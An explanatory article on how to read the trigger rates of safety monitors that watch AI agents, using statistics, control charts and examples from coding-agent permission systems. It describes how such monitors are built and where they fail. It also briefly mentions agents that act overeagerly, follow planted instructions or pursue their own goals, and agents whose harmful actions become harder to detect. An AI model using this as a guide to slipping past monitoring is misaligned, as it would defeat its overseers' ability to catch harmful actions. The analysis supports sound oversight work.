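# What a Safety Monitor's Trigger Rate Reveals About the Monitor and About the AI System It Watches

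## Monitors, triggers and overrides, with a worked example

A safety monitor is a program, a set of rules or a person that checks what an AI agent does and can step in. Besides answering questions, an agent takes actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. The monitor triggers when it blocks an action, flags it or stops to ask someone. Its trigger rate is the number of triggers divided by the number of things it checked.

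An operator can read the trigger rate off a log without judging whether each block was right or searching for the harmful actions that got through. However, several different causes can produce the same rate. A high rate may mean that the monitor is too strict, a low rate that it is too lax, and a rising rate that the agent is getting worse, but the rate alone doesn't establish any of these. Telling the causes apart requires some vocabulary.

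### From proposed action to override

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a monitor stands in for the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. The agent first proposes an action, such as deleting branches from a shared code repository. Fixed rules allow routine actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, without further checks. Everything else goes to the monitor, a second language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. The monitor's first pass is a fast yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, the monitor reviews it again more slowly, with explicit reasoning, and the second verdict is final. After a block, the agent receives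 the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system turns to a person.

A person can also reverse a single block. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes settings that let the user open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one, so that the agent may retry it. A decision to allow an action the monitor flagged is an override. Users can also give approval in conversation, but it must be specific. Telling the agent that it can "force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a branch) doesn't count as approval unless the user also names the branch.

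Other products involve the human differently. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems, 4 plugins and 5 academic papers with a mechanism that pauses the agent for a human decision. Some ask the human about each action, and others ask about a whole plan. The coding tool Cursor can wait to ask until its risk estimate passes a threshold.

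That threshold determines how strict a monitor is. In the general form given by *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, the monitor turns everything observed so far into one number, *s*, and triggers as soon as *s* exceeds a fixed value, δ. Lowering δ makes the monitor stricter. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports results for one monitor of coding agents at two thresholds, using recordings of successful and failed runs. At 0.957, the monitor caught 11.3% of the failures and raised no false alarms. At 0.750, it caught 85.2% of the failures, and 86.4% of its triggers were correct. The paper recommends the higher threshold when a trigger automatically resets the agent, because a mistake there is harmful, and the lower one when a trigger only alerts a person.

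The classifier in auto mode outputs yes or no, so the wording of its rules and the choice of model that applies them largely determine how strict it is, as a threshold would for a monitor that outputs a score. Since launch, the default classifier has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, and successive versions of Claude Code have added rules, including one against requesting credentials from a cloud machine's metadata service. A monitor can therefore become stricter or laxer without any operator changing a setting.

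### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Suppose every checked action is either harmful or harmless. A harmful action that sets off the monitor is caught, and one that does not is missed. A harmless action that sets off the monitor is a false alarm, and one that does not is correctly passed. The rates that matter are all calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
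|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful actions | all checked actions |
| Catch rate (sensitivity, recall) | caught | caught + missed |
| False positive rate | false alarms | false alarms + correctly passed |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | caught | caught + false alarms |
| Trigger rate | caught + false alarms | all checked actions |

The catch rate and the false positive rate describe the monitor, at least on a given kind of work. The base rate describes the agent and its work. Precision and the trigger rate depend on the monitor, the agent and the work.

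Whether an action is harmful is a judgement, and for auto mode it depends largely on what the user authorised. Blocking the deletion of remote branches is correct if the user said only "clean up old branches", but not if the user asked for exactly that deletion. Even a correct trigger does not always call for a response. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, examined 168 hospital alarms that had correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, and found that in 93% of them the rhythm did not last long enough to warrant treatment. An alarm is actionable if it is correct and also gives someone something to do.

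Published figures for the "false alarm rate" are not always comparable, because papers use the phrase in different senses. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, defines it as the false positive rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, and argues that computer security needs a value near 1 in 100,000. The same paper then calls "a 50% false alarm rate" intolerable, but here the 50% is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Early Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit*, use the phrase only in this second sense. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* uses a third sense, the number of false alarms divided by the length of the recording.

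The more technical term, "false positive rate", can also mean a share of alarms, so readers need to check the denominator whichever term is used. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* gives a "false positive rate" of 40% for a conventional heart monitor because 8 of its 20 high-priority alarms were false. Weather forecasters call the share of warnings that were false the false alarm *ratio*, and the share of non-events that drew a warning the false alarm *rate*. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* warns readers not to confuse the two. But *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), in which a group of meteorologists correct their own mistake, found that 10 of 26 journal articles using the terms departed from the accepted definitions.

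### Too strict, too lax, degrading, or doing different work

A monitor is too strict when its false positive rate is higher than the operator would accept given its catch rate. It is too lax when its catch rate is lower than the operator needs. The acceptable rates depend on how much harm false alarms and missed actions cause where the monitor runs. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, as Axelsson notes, so moving it reduces one fault but worsens the other. A poor monitor can have both faults at once, blocking harmless work while letting dangerous commands through, and no change of threshold will fix both.

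The agent is degrading when it proposes harmful actions more often on the same tasks, which raises the base rate. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it may overeagerly go beyond what the user approved, make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Planted instructions complicate the definition because a wave of them would raise the base rate even if the agent had not changed. An agent can also degrade without raising the base rate. If its harmful actions become harder to recognise but no more frequent, the catch rate falls, and from outside the monitor appears to have become lax.

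Another possibility is that neither system is at fault and the case mix, meaning the kinds of task, user or patient the monitor checks, has changed. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions in routine editing and 2% in deployment work, where software goes live. If deployment grows from a tenth of the harmless actions to a fifth, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.29% to 0.48%, even though the agent and monitor behave as before on each kind of task. A change in case mix can also shift the base rate. Hospitals face the same problem, and Kim and colleagues warn that a model for predicting cardiac arrest may perform differently in different types of intensive care unit.

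Anthropic gives two of these causes for the same event, a run of repeated blocks. In its engineering account, it describes the limit of three consecutive blocks as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying after being blocked, which puts the fault in the agent. In its user documentation, it explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, which puts the fault in the monitor. The count of blocks is the same under both explanations.

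### The unit of counting

The same triggers can also give very different rates depending on the denominator. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 went to a reviewing model, which refused 7. After 4 refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. The 7 refusals are about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions, while the 3 interruptions to the user are 0.03% of all actions. Trębacz and colleagues add that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox's configuration. An operator who enlarges the sandbox sends fewer harmless actions to review, so the rate per reviewed action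 can rise with no increase in refusals.

Counting by session changes the trigger rate more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions one corporate customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block. This is compatible with a false positive rate of 0.4% per action. If triggers occurred independently at 0.4% per checked action, a session of 25 checked actions would contain at least one about 10% of the time (1 − 0.996²⁵), and a session of 200 about 55% of the time. Real triggers probably cluster, since a blocked agent often tries again, and clustering lowers the share of sessions affected. Even so, longer sessions alone raise the per-session rate. *Progress Probes $P^2$* similarly counts a successful robot run as one false positive if the score crosses the threshold at any step.

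The base rate also depends on the unit counted. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day at a small computer installation, each leaving traces in about ten log records. That is two harmful events a day if the unit is an intrusion, or about twenty if it is a log record.

The number of alarms per day depends on the volume of work as well as on the detector. McHugh (2000), criticising an evaluation of network intrusion detectors, noted that the same data could yield any number of false alarms per day if the timestamps were changed. McHugh estimated that at more realistic traffic levels the daily figure might rise ten- to a hundredfold with the detectors unchanged. Alarms per day are still a proper measure of how much work falls on the people who answer them, provided that the volume is also stated. DARPA, the US defence research agency that sponsored the work, had set a target of 0.1% for false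 alarms, and McHugh complained that it had not specified "0.1% of what". For judging a detector, McHugh proposed a stricter denominator, the number of times the system actually reached a decision.

### The running example

In this example, an operator's agents produce 1,000,000 checked actions a week, meaning actions that reached the monitor and got a verdict. Of these, 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The monitor has a catch rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. Both of the monitor's rates follow figures that Anthropic published for auto mode in 2026, but the catch rate is based on only 52 harmful actions. The base rate is an assumption.

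| In one week | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor triggers | 83 caught | about 4,000 false alarms | about 4,083 |
| Monitor does not trigger | 17 missed | about 995,900 correctly passed | about 995,917 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The operator's log fills in only the right-hand column, with 4,083 triggers in a million checked actions, or 0.41%. The other two columns have to be filled in from other evidence. Base-rate arithmetic can show which combinations of agent and monitor would produce a given total. A control chart, which plots a rate over time with limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses, can show that the rate has changed, but not why. Where people respond to the triggers, experiments can measure how their responses change when alarms are frequent, rare or mostly false. In hospital recordings, experts have reviewed the alarms and labelled them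 true or false, information that a count of alarms lacks. Override records show where people disagreed with a monitor, provided they were paying attention. Published figures from monitors of AI agents give a sense of the sizes involved. Seeded tests, which plant cases whose right answer the tester already knows, come closest to measuring the catch rate and the false positive rate directly, and so to distinguishing a change in the monitor from a change in the agent.

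## What base-rate arithmetic can extract from a trigger rate

Every trigger is either a caught harmful action or a false alarm, so the trigger rate is the sum of two parts. Call the base rate π, the catch rate S and the false positive rate F. Harmful actions make up a share π of everything the monitor checks, and it flags a share S of them, which contributes πS. Harmless actions make up the other 1 − π, and it flags a share F of those, which contributes (1 − π)F. The trigger rate T is therefore:

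T = πS + (1 − π)F

In the running example this gives 0.0001 × 0.83 + 0.9999 × 0.004 = 0.00408, or 4,083 triggers in a million checked actions. But the operator sees only T and has to infer the quantities on the right-hand side from it.

### Three unknowns in one number

One equation cannot determine three unknowns, and very different situations fit this one. Each of the five weeks in the table below would produce 4,083 logged triggers.

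| Week of 1,000,000 checked actions | Harmful actions | Catch rate | False positive rate | Caught | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 83% | 0.400% | 83 | 4,000 | 17 |
| Agents do no harm | 0 | any | 0.408% | 0 | 4,083 | 0 |
| Monitor misses all harm | 100 | 0% | 0.408% | 0 | 4,083 | 100 |
| Much worse agents, better monitor | 3,719 | 83% | 0.100% | 3,087 | 996 | 632 |
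| Disastrous agents, lax monitor | 40,830 | 10% | 0% | 4,083 | 0 | 36,747 |

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If the agents in the running example start proposing twice as many harmful actions, weekly triggers rise from 4,083 to about 4,165, or 2%. If instead the false positive rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5%, triggers rise to about 5,083, or 24%, which is about twelve times the increase from doubling the harmful actions. An increase in the false positive rate from 0.400% to about 0.408% would add roughly the same 83 triggers as the doubling does. Even if the monitor stopped catching harmful actions, the total would fall by only 2%. Control charts address how long it takes to detect a change of that size, but even a perfectly measured 2% rise would have at least two explanations.

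The imbalance comes from the weights in the equation. In a week, F applies to 999,900 actions and S to 100. When harm is rare, the trigger rate is therefore very nearly the false positive rate, with a small and variable contribution from harmful actions.

### What the rate does bound

The equation still limits the possible values of S and F. T is a weighted average of the two, so it must lie between them. If the monitor flags harmful actions at least as readily as harmless ones, then F ≤ T ≤ S. The operator can therefore conclude, without knowing anything about the agents, that the false positive rate is at most 0.41%. The catch rate must also be at least 0.41%, but that bound is too low to be useful.

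An operator who roughly knows the base rate can put an upper limit on precision, the share of triggers that are correct. Precision equals πS/T, and S cannot exceed 1, so precision cannot exceed π/T. If the operator has good reason to think that at most 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, then at most 0.0001/0.00408, or about 2.4%, of the triggers are correct, however good the monitor is. (The true figure in the example is 2.0%.) The operator can conclude that most triggers are false alarms even if the estimate of π is rough, because this is true whenever π is below half of T. Here that means fewer than about 2,040 harmful actions in a million, about twenty times the assumed maximum of 100.

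Computer security researchers reached this result early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the 2000 journal version of the 1999 paper, Axelsson calculated the precision an intrusion detector could reach at a small installation. Intrusions there touch about 20 of the million log records produced each day, so π is 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Cutting its catch rate to 70% would lower precision only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises attacks. Several detectors then described in the literature had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than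 1 in 100,000, although a few came close to it.

The percentages depend on the assumed number of intrusions, for which Axelsson had little data, but false alarms would still dominate if that number were quite different. Axelsson estimated that intrusions would have to reach something like 30% of activity to change the calculation, and an installation with that many intrusions would have more serious problems.

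Low precision doesn't by itself make a monitor too strict. The running example has about 48 false alarms for each catch, which might be worthwhile if a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a missed action could wipe a production database. The operator at least has the false-alarm rate needed for that judgement, because F must lie between 0.398% and 0.408% if π is no more than 1 in 10,000, whatever the catch rate.

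The trigger rate alone cannot show that a monitor is too lax. Suppose the log shows only 50 triggers in a million actions. At most 50 of these were false alarms, so the monitor wrongly interrupts few people. But the log does not reveal how many harmful actions the monitor missed, because missed actions make up a share π(1 − S) of the total, and this term does not appear in T. If there were 10 harmful actions, the monitor may have caught them all, but if there were 100, it missed at least 50 and perhaps all of them.

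A low trigger rate can prove that a monitor is too lax only when harm is more common than triggers. The catch rate cannot exceed T/π, so if 1,000 of those million actions were harmful, the monitor with 50 triggers caught at most 5% of them. To show that triggers are mostly false, the operator needs only a rough upper limit on the amount of harm. Showing that the monitor is missing harm requires a lower limit, so someone has to find harmful actions that the monitor let through. This is the main reason "too strict" is easier to establish from a trigger rate than "too lax".

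When nearly all actions are harmless, nearly all the actions that a monitor passes will be harmless too, even if it detects nothing. In the running example, 99.998% of the actions that the monitor passes are harmless, but the figure would still be 99.99% if the monitor never triggered. Axelsson called taking comfort from such a figure the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

Axelsson reports that in the DARPA evaluation of intrusion detectors, which McHugh criticised, catch rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors, but false positive rates did not rise correspondingly. He suspected this was only because the testers had varied the attacks and left the ordinary traffic alone. On a network where attacks are rare, such a drop in the catch rate would barely change the number of alarms.

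### Strictness and discriminating power

Lowering a monitor's threshold tends to raise both its catch rate, S, and its false positive rate, F. How high S is for a given F depends on the monitor's discriminating power, meaning how well its scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones. The usual way to show this is a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots S against F for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, while improving its discriminating power raises the whole curve.

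In an invented example, two monitors give harmless actions scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful actions get scores with the same spread but a higher mean, 3.6 for monitor A and 2.5 for monitor B. As before, 100 actions in a million are harmful.

| Threshold | False positive rate (both) | A: catch rate | A: triggers | B: catch rate | B: triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
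| 3.00 | 0.13% | 73% | 1,422 | 31% | 1,381 |
| 2.65 | 0.40% | 83% | 4,107 | 44% | 4,068 |
| 2.00 | 2.28% | 95% | 22,842 | 69% | 22,817 |

In the table, the number of triggers follows the threshold closely but hardly differs between a good monitor and a poor one at the same threshold. At a threshold of 2.65, A catches nearly twice as much harm as B, yet their trigger counts are within 1% of each other. To catch 83% of harm, as A does, B would need a threshold of about 1.55 and would trigger roughly 61,000 times, fifteen times as often as A.

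An operator who saw B running at that setting might well call it too strict and raise the threshold. That would remove most of the false alarms but also about half of the catches. A monitor with more discriminating power would be a better remedy, but the trigger rate can't show that poor discrimination is the problem.

Doctors who read chest X-rays face the same trade-off. Radiologists differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia, which could reflect differences in caution or in skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimated that skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. According to a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the study covered more than 4 million potential cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed ones. In the paper's model, radiologists regard a missed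 case as worse than a false diagnosis, so the less skilled ones sensibly set lower thresholds for diagnosis. Chan and colleagues also found that policies to improve skill would do better than uniform guidelines on when to diagnose. If monitors of AI agents are tuned similarly, a high trigger rate may be a reasonable response to a limited ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, in which case ordering the monitor to trigger less would make things worse.

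Knowing a monitor's precision as well as its trigger rate is still not enough to determine how strict the monitor is. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) shows this for police searches of drivers, where the search rate corresponds to the trigger rate and the hit rate, the share of searches that find something, corresponds to precision. The paper constructs two hypothetical situations involving "red" and "blue" drivers, and each group's search and hit rates are the same in both. The standard tests therefore suggest in both that police search red drivers on weaker grounds, but in one of them police search blue drivers at a 25% chance of guilt and red drivers only at 30%. The tests can mislead because the hit rate is an average over everyone searched, including drivers far above the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread within each group as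 well as on the threshold. Similarly, monitors of different strictness can have the same trigger rate and precision if risk is spread differently across the actions of the agents they watch.

### Rates that follow a rule or a complaint

In some systems, the operator chooses the trigger rate in advance. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may set the monitor to flag the highest-scoring 0.4% of actions each week, whatever their scores. T is then 0.4% by construction, and the score threshold changes as needed to keep it there.

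Suppose Monitor A has a fixed quota of 4,000 triggers per million actions. When 100 of those actions are harmful, the threshold is about 2.66 and A misses 17 of them. If the agents become a hundred times as harmful, so that 10,000 actions in a million are harmful, the higher-scoring harmful actions push harmless ones out of the quota and the threshold rises to about 3.87. Nearly 99% of the triggers are now correct, but A misses about 6,000 harmful actions. An operator who watched the trigger rate would see no change, and one who watched precision would think the monitor had improved. The rise in the threshold would signal the problem, so the threshold is worth logging.

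A rule can also constrain a rate without fixing it exactly. *Docs are ROCs (2020)*, which reanalyses studies comparing doctors with AI systems, found a highly unusual distribution among radiologists reading mammograms. According to the paper, this is likely because health services monitor the readers' false positive rates to standardise how many patients go on to a biopsy.

Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic language model, has classifiers that check users' queries and hand some of them to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a "fallback". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and then retrained the classifier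 on them. The rate fell because the rules changed, so the drop is not evidence that users had become less dangerous.

An 85% cut in fallbacks on an unchanged set of queries leaves 15% of the old number. The size of the cut doesn't reveal what share of the old fallbacks were correct, but if it was more than 15%, the update must have let through some queries that the classifier used to catch correctly. If the share was lower, the update may have let none of those through.

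Companies can also announce a rise in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats, and that it was working to reduce them. The statement followed criticism of safeguards that restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models.

Users can also loosen the rules themselves. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Because each new rule removes prompts, the number of permission prompts per user would tend to fall even if the agent proposed the same commands as before.

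### Working back to the base rate

If an operator has measured S and F separately, the mixture equation can run in reverse. Collecting the terms in π gives T = F + π(S − F), and therefore π = (T − F)/(S − F). Medical statisticians usually write this with the specificity, the share of harmless cases that a test correctly passes, which equals 1 − F:

π = (T + specificity − 1) / (S + specificity − 1)

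This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen (1978) proposed it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* because the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. It returns the right answer with the exact figures from the running example, (0.0040826 − 0.004)/(0.83 − 0.004) = 0.0001.

The denominator, S − F, is a problem when the monitor is poor at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. If S equals F, the monitor flags both kinds at the same rate and the formula divides by zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a test gives the same rate of positives whatever the true prevalence. A program that flagged 0.41% of actions at random would match the running example's trigger rate, but its flags would provide no information about the agents.

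If T comes out below the assumed F, the numerator is negative, and so is the estimated base rate. Some researchers then set the estimate to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a catch rate of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, which makes F 3.2%, so the paper counted any observed rate below that as zero. Doing the same for a safety monitor would be risky. A T below F may be due to chance, but it may also mean that the measured F doesn't apply to the current work, which, as Edwards and colleagues point out, is a reason to distrust the inputs.

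A positive estimate can also be useless if T is close to F. Suppose the operator believes that F is 0.40% and it is really 0.41%. The correction then gives 221 harmful actions in a million when there are really 100. If F is really 0.39%, it gives −21. Measuring F precisely enough to avoid such errors takes many labelled actions. When harm is rare, the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues implies that uncertainty about F adds a standard error of roughly √(F(1 − F)/r)/(S − F) to the estimated base rate, where r is the number of harmless actions used to measure F. The operator would need about 580,000 labelled harmless actions to reduce that error to 100 in a million, which is as large as the base rate itself. Reducing it to 25 in a million would take more than nine million, which is over two months of the operator's entire traffic.

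### The Santa Clara antibody survey

This weakness was central to a public dispute in 2020. In early April, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19, and 50 of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for demographics, the first report estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county's residents had been infected. That meant there were 50 to 85 times as many infections as reported cases, which implied a much lower death rate among infected people than other estimates suggested.

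Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the figures. With a catch rate of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns the 1.5% positive rate into an estimated infected share of 1.3%. But the specificity came from only 401 samples known to contain no antibodies, 2 of which tested positive. If the true false positive rate was 1.5%, all 50 positives in the survey could have been false, and such a test would still give 2 or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time. Once Gelman and Carpenter allowed for this uncertainty, their 95% interval for the infected share ran from 0 to 1.8%.

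More data reduced the uncertainty but did not eliminate it. The survey's researchers gathered more test results on known negatives, and *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that the test was now correct on 3,308 of 3,324 in total. At that error rate, about 16 of the survey's 50 positives would be false, and most of the rest would be real. The published version of the survey, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), accordingly reports that 1.2% were infected before demographic weighting, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, and 2.8% after weighting.

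The remaining disagreement was about whether error rates carry over from one setting to another. Gelman and Carpenter, working from the second draft, noted that its 13 studies of specificity were not consistent with a single error rate, so pooling them made the result look more certain than it was. When they let the rates vary between studies, with a fairly strong assumption about how much they could vary, the interval became 0.1% to 2.1%. With a weaker assumption, the upper end rose to 16%, because only three studies had measured the catch rate. They concluded that the survey was consistent with the original claims and also with almost no infections. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* similarly found that the plausible values for the test's precision in this survey covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

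The Santa Clara researchers observed a rate about three times their best estimate of the false positive rate. The operator in the running example is in a harder position, because the operator's observed rate is 2% above the estimated false positive rate.

### AI judges

In late 2025, researchers began applying the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the share of answers a judge marks correct is, like T, a mixture of true and false positives. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overstate a model's accuracy if the true value is below 75% and understate it if the true value is higher. They propose having people label a calibration set, estimating the judge's two error rates from it, and applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with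 an interval that includes the uncertainty in those rates. When they used GPT-4.1-mini to judge six models on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from human votes between pairs of answers, the correction reduced the bias for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Accuracy is often near 50%, so a couple of hundred labelled answers can give a usable estimate of it. For harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases, the error in the estimate would be larger than the rate itself.

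Lee and colleagues also show that the correction stays valid when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same. Applied to a monitor, this result covers an agent that starts to propose more harmful actions of the same kinds as before. It does not cover an agent whose harmful actions become harder to recognise, or whose harmless actions start to look suspicious.

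Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether that assumption holds when the evaluated model changes. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, graded two models' answers to biology exam questions. Its S − F was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing the judge's error rates from one model for another introduces a bias that grows as S − F shrinks. In the biology test, this led to a confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting a comparison.

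The same problem arises when an operator replaces an agent with a newer version. The new agent may phrase commands differently or take on harder tasks, which may shift both S and F. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, for instance, found that on deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed significantly more than the 17% of harmful actions that Anthropic reports. To find out whether an upgrade made the agent more harmful, the operator would therefore first have to label a sample of the new agent's actions, including some that the monitor let through.

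## What control charts can detect and what they cannot attribute

An operator who can't infer the base rate from the trigger rate can still check whether this week's trigger rate differs from earlier ones. Even when nothing has changed, a monitor that averages 4,083 triggers a week will almost never record exactly that number. Factories had the same difficulty with defective parts. According to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a modern control chart in a May 1924 memorandum.

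### Common causes, special causes and the p-chart

Shewhart distinguished two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present, such as which users are busy this week and what they ask for. Special causes, also called assignable causes, come from outside the usual pattern, such as a new version of the classifier or a wave of web pages with planted instructions. A control chart should signal when a special cause is present and not otherwise. A signal with no real change behind it is a false signal, which is different from a false alarm by the monitor.

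The p-chart is the control chart for proportions. To build one, the operator first collects a baseline. Shewhart's rule of thumb, which NIST quotes, is to take at least 25 samples under what seem to be the same conditions, or about half a year of weekly counts. The operator then investigates any odd points, discards those with a known special cause and recalculates the baseline.

The centre line is the baseline trigger rate, p̄, which is 0.408% in the running example. The control limits lie three standard deviations on either side:

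p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here n is the number of actions checked each week. When n is 1,000,000, one standard deviation is 0.0064 percentage points, or about 64 triggers. The limits are therefore about 3,891 and 4,274 triggers, and a weekly count outside them is a signal. According to JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation*, Shewhart chose three standard deviations because that distance balances detecting real changes against avoiding false signals.

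The usual measure of a chart's performance is its average run length, the mean number of points plotted before it signals. The run length should be long when nothing has changed. A normally distributed count falls outside three-sigma limits 0.27% of the time, so the chart gives a false signal about once every 370 points, or about once every seven years if points are plotted weekly. After a real change, the run length should be short, because it is then the delay in detecting the change.

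### Charts that accumulate small shifts

A p-chart judges each week separately, so ten weeks in a row just below the upper limit produce no signal. Engineers at Western Electric added rules for such patterns, including one for eight consecutive points on the same side of the centre line. NIST warns that the full set of rules raises the rate of false signals to about one in 92 points.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a more economical solution. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which this week's count exceeds the centre line. The chart keeps a running total, C:

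C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

A CUSUM chart signals a rise when its running total, C, exceeds a decision limit, h, and a second total is used to detect falls. The allowance k is subtracted every week so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. The University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explains that the best k is half the shift to be detected, so the common choice of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. According to NIST, a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes an average of 10.4 points to detect such a shift, compared with 44 for a Shewhart chart. For shifts of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster.

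An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart plots an average that gives less weight to older weeks. Each new value is λ times this week's rate plus (1 − λ) times the previous average, where λ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller λ gives older weeks more weight. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 matched the CUSUM almost exactly on a shift of one standard deviation when both had the same rate of false signals.

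Textbook settings may not carry over to real data. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical risk models, ran a CUSUM on a measure of fairness between groups of patients, with drift injected at a known time in 48 runs. None of the decision limits it tried (4, 6 and 8 standard deviations) detected the drift in every run. The chart missed drift in one group of patients, where it almost never gave false signals, and gave false signals in another, where it never missed drift, so the same limit was apparently too high for the first group and too low for the second. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default limit, and advises choosing an acceptable rate of false signals in advance and calibrating the limit on data from the site where the chart will be used.

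### Detection delays in the running example

The table shows both charts applied to the running example, assuming that triggers are independent. The last two columns give the average number of weeks before a signal.

| What changes | Expected weekly triggers | Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,083 | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| Harmful actions double to 200 | 4,165 | +1.3 | 22 | 7 |
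| False positive rate rises to 0.408% | 4,165 | +1.3 | 22 | 7 |
| Monitor stops catching any harm | 4,000 | −1.3 | 23 | 7 |
| Harmful actions double and catch rate halves | 4,082 | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| False positive rate rises to 0.5% | 5,083 | +15.7 | 1 | 1 |

When harmful actions double, the mean rises to 4,165, which is 109 triggers, or 1.69 of the new standard deviations, below the upper limit of 4,274. A normally distributed count exceeds its mean by that much in about 4.6% of weeks, so the first count above the limit takes an average of about 1/0.046 ≈ 22 weeks. The CUSUM total grows by an average of 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 per week, reaching about 4.8 after six weeks and 5.6 after seven. A standard approximation that allows for random fluctuation also gives an average of 7.0 weeks to a CUSUM signal.

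During the 22-week delay, the agents would propose about 2,200 more harmful actions than before, and about 370 of those would get past the monitor. Harmful actions would have to more than triple for a Shewhart chart to have even a 50% chance of signalling in any given week. The charts reveal a stricter monitor much sooner than they reveal more dangerous agents, since a rise in the false positive rate to 0.5% is unmistakable in the first week.

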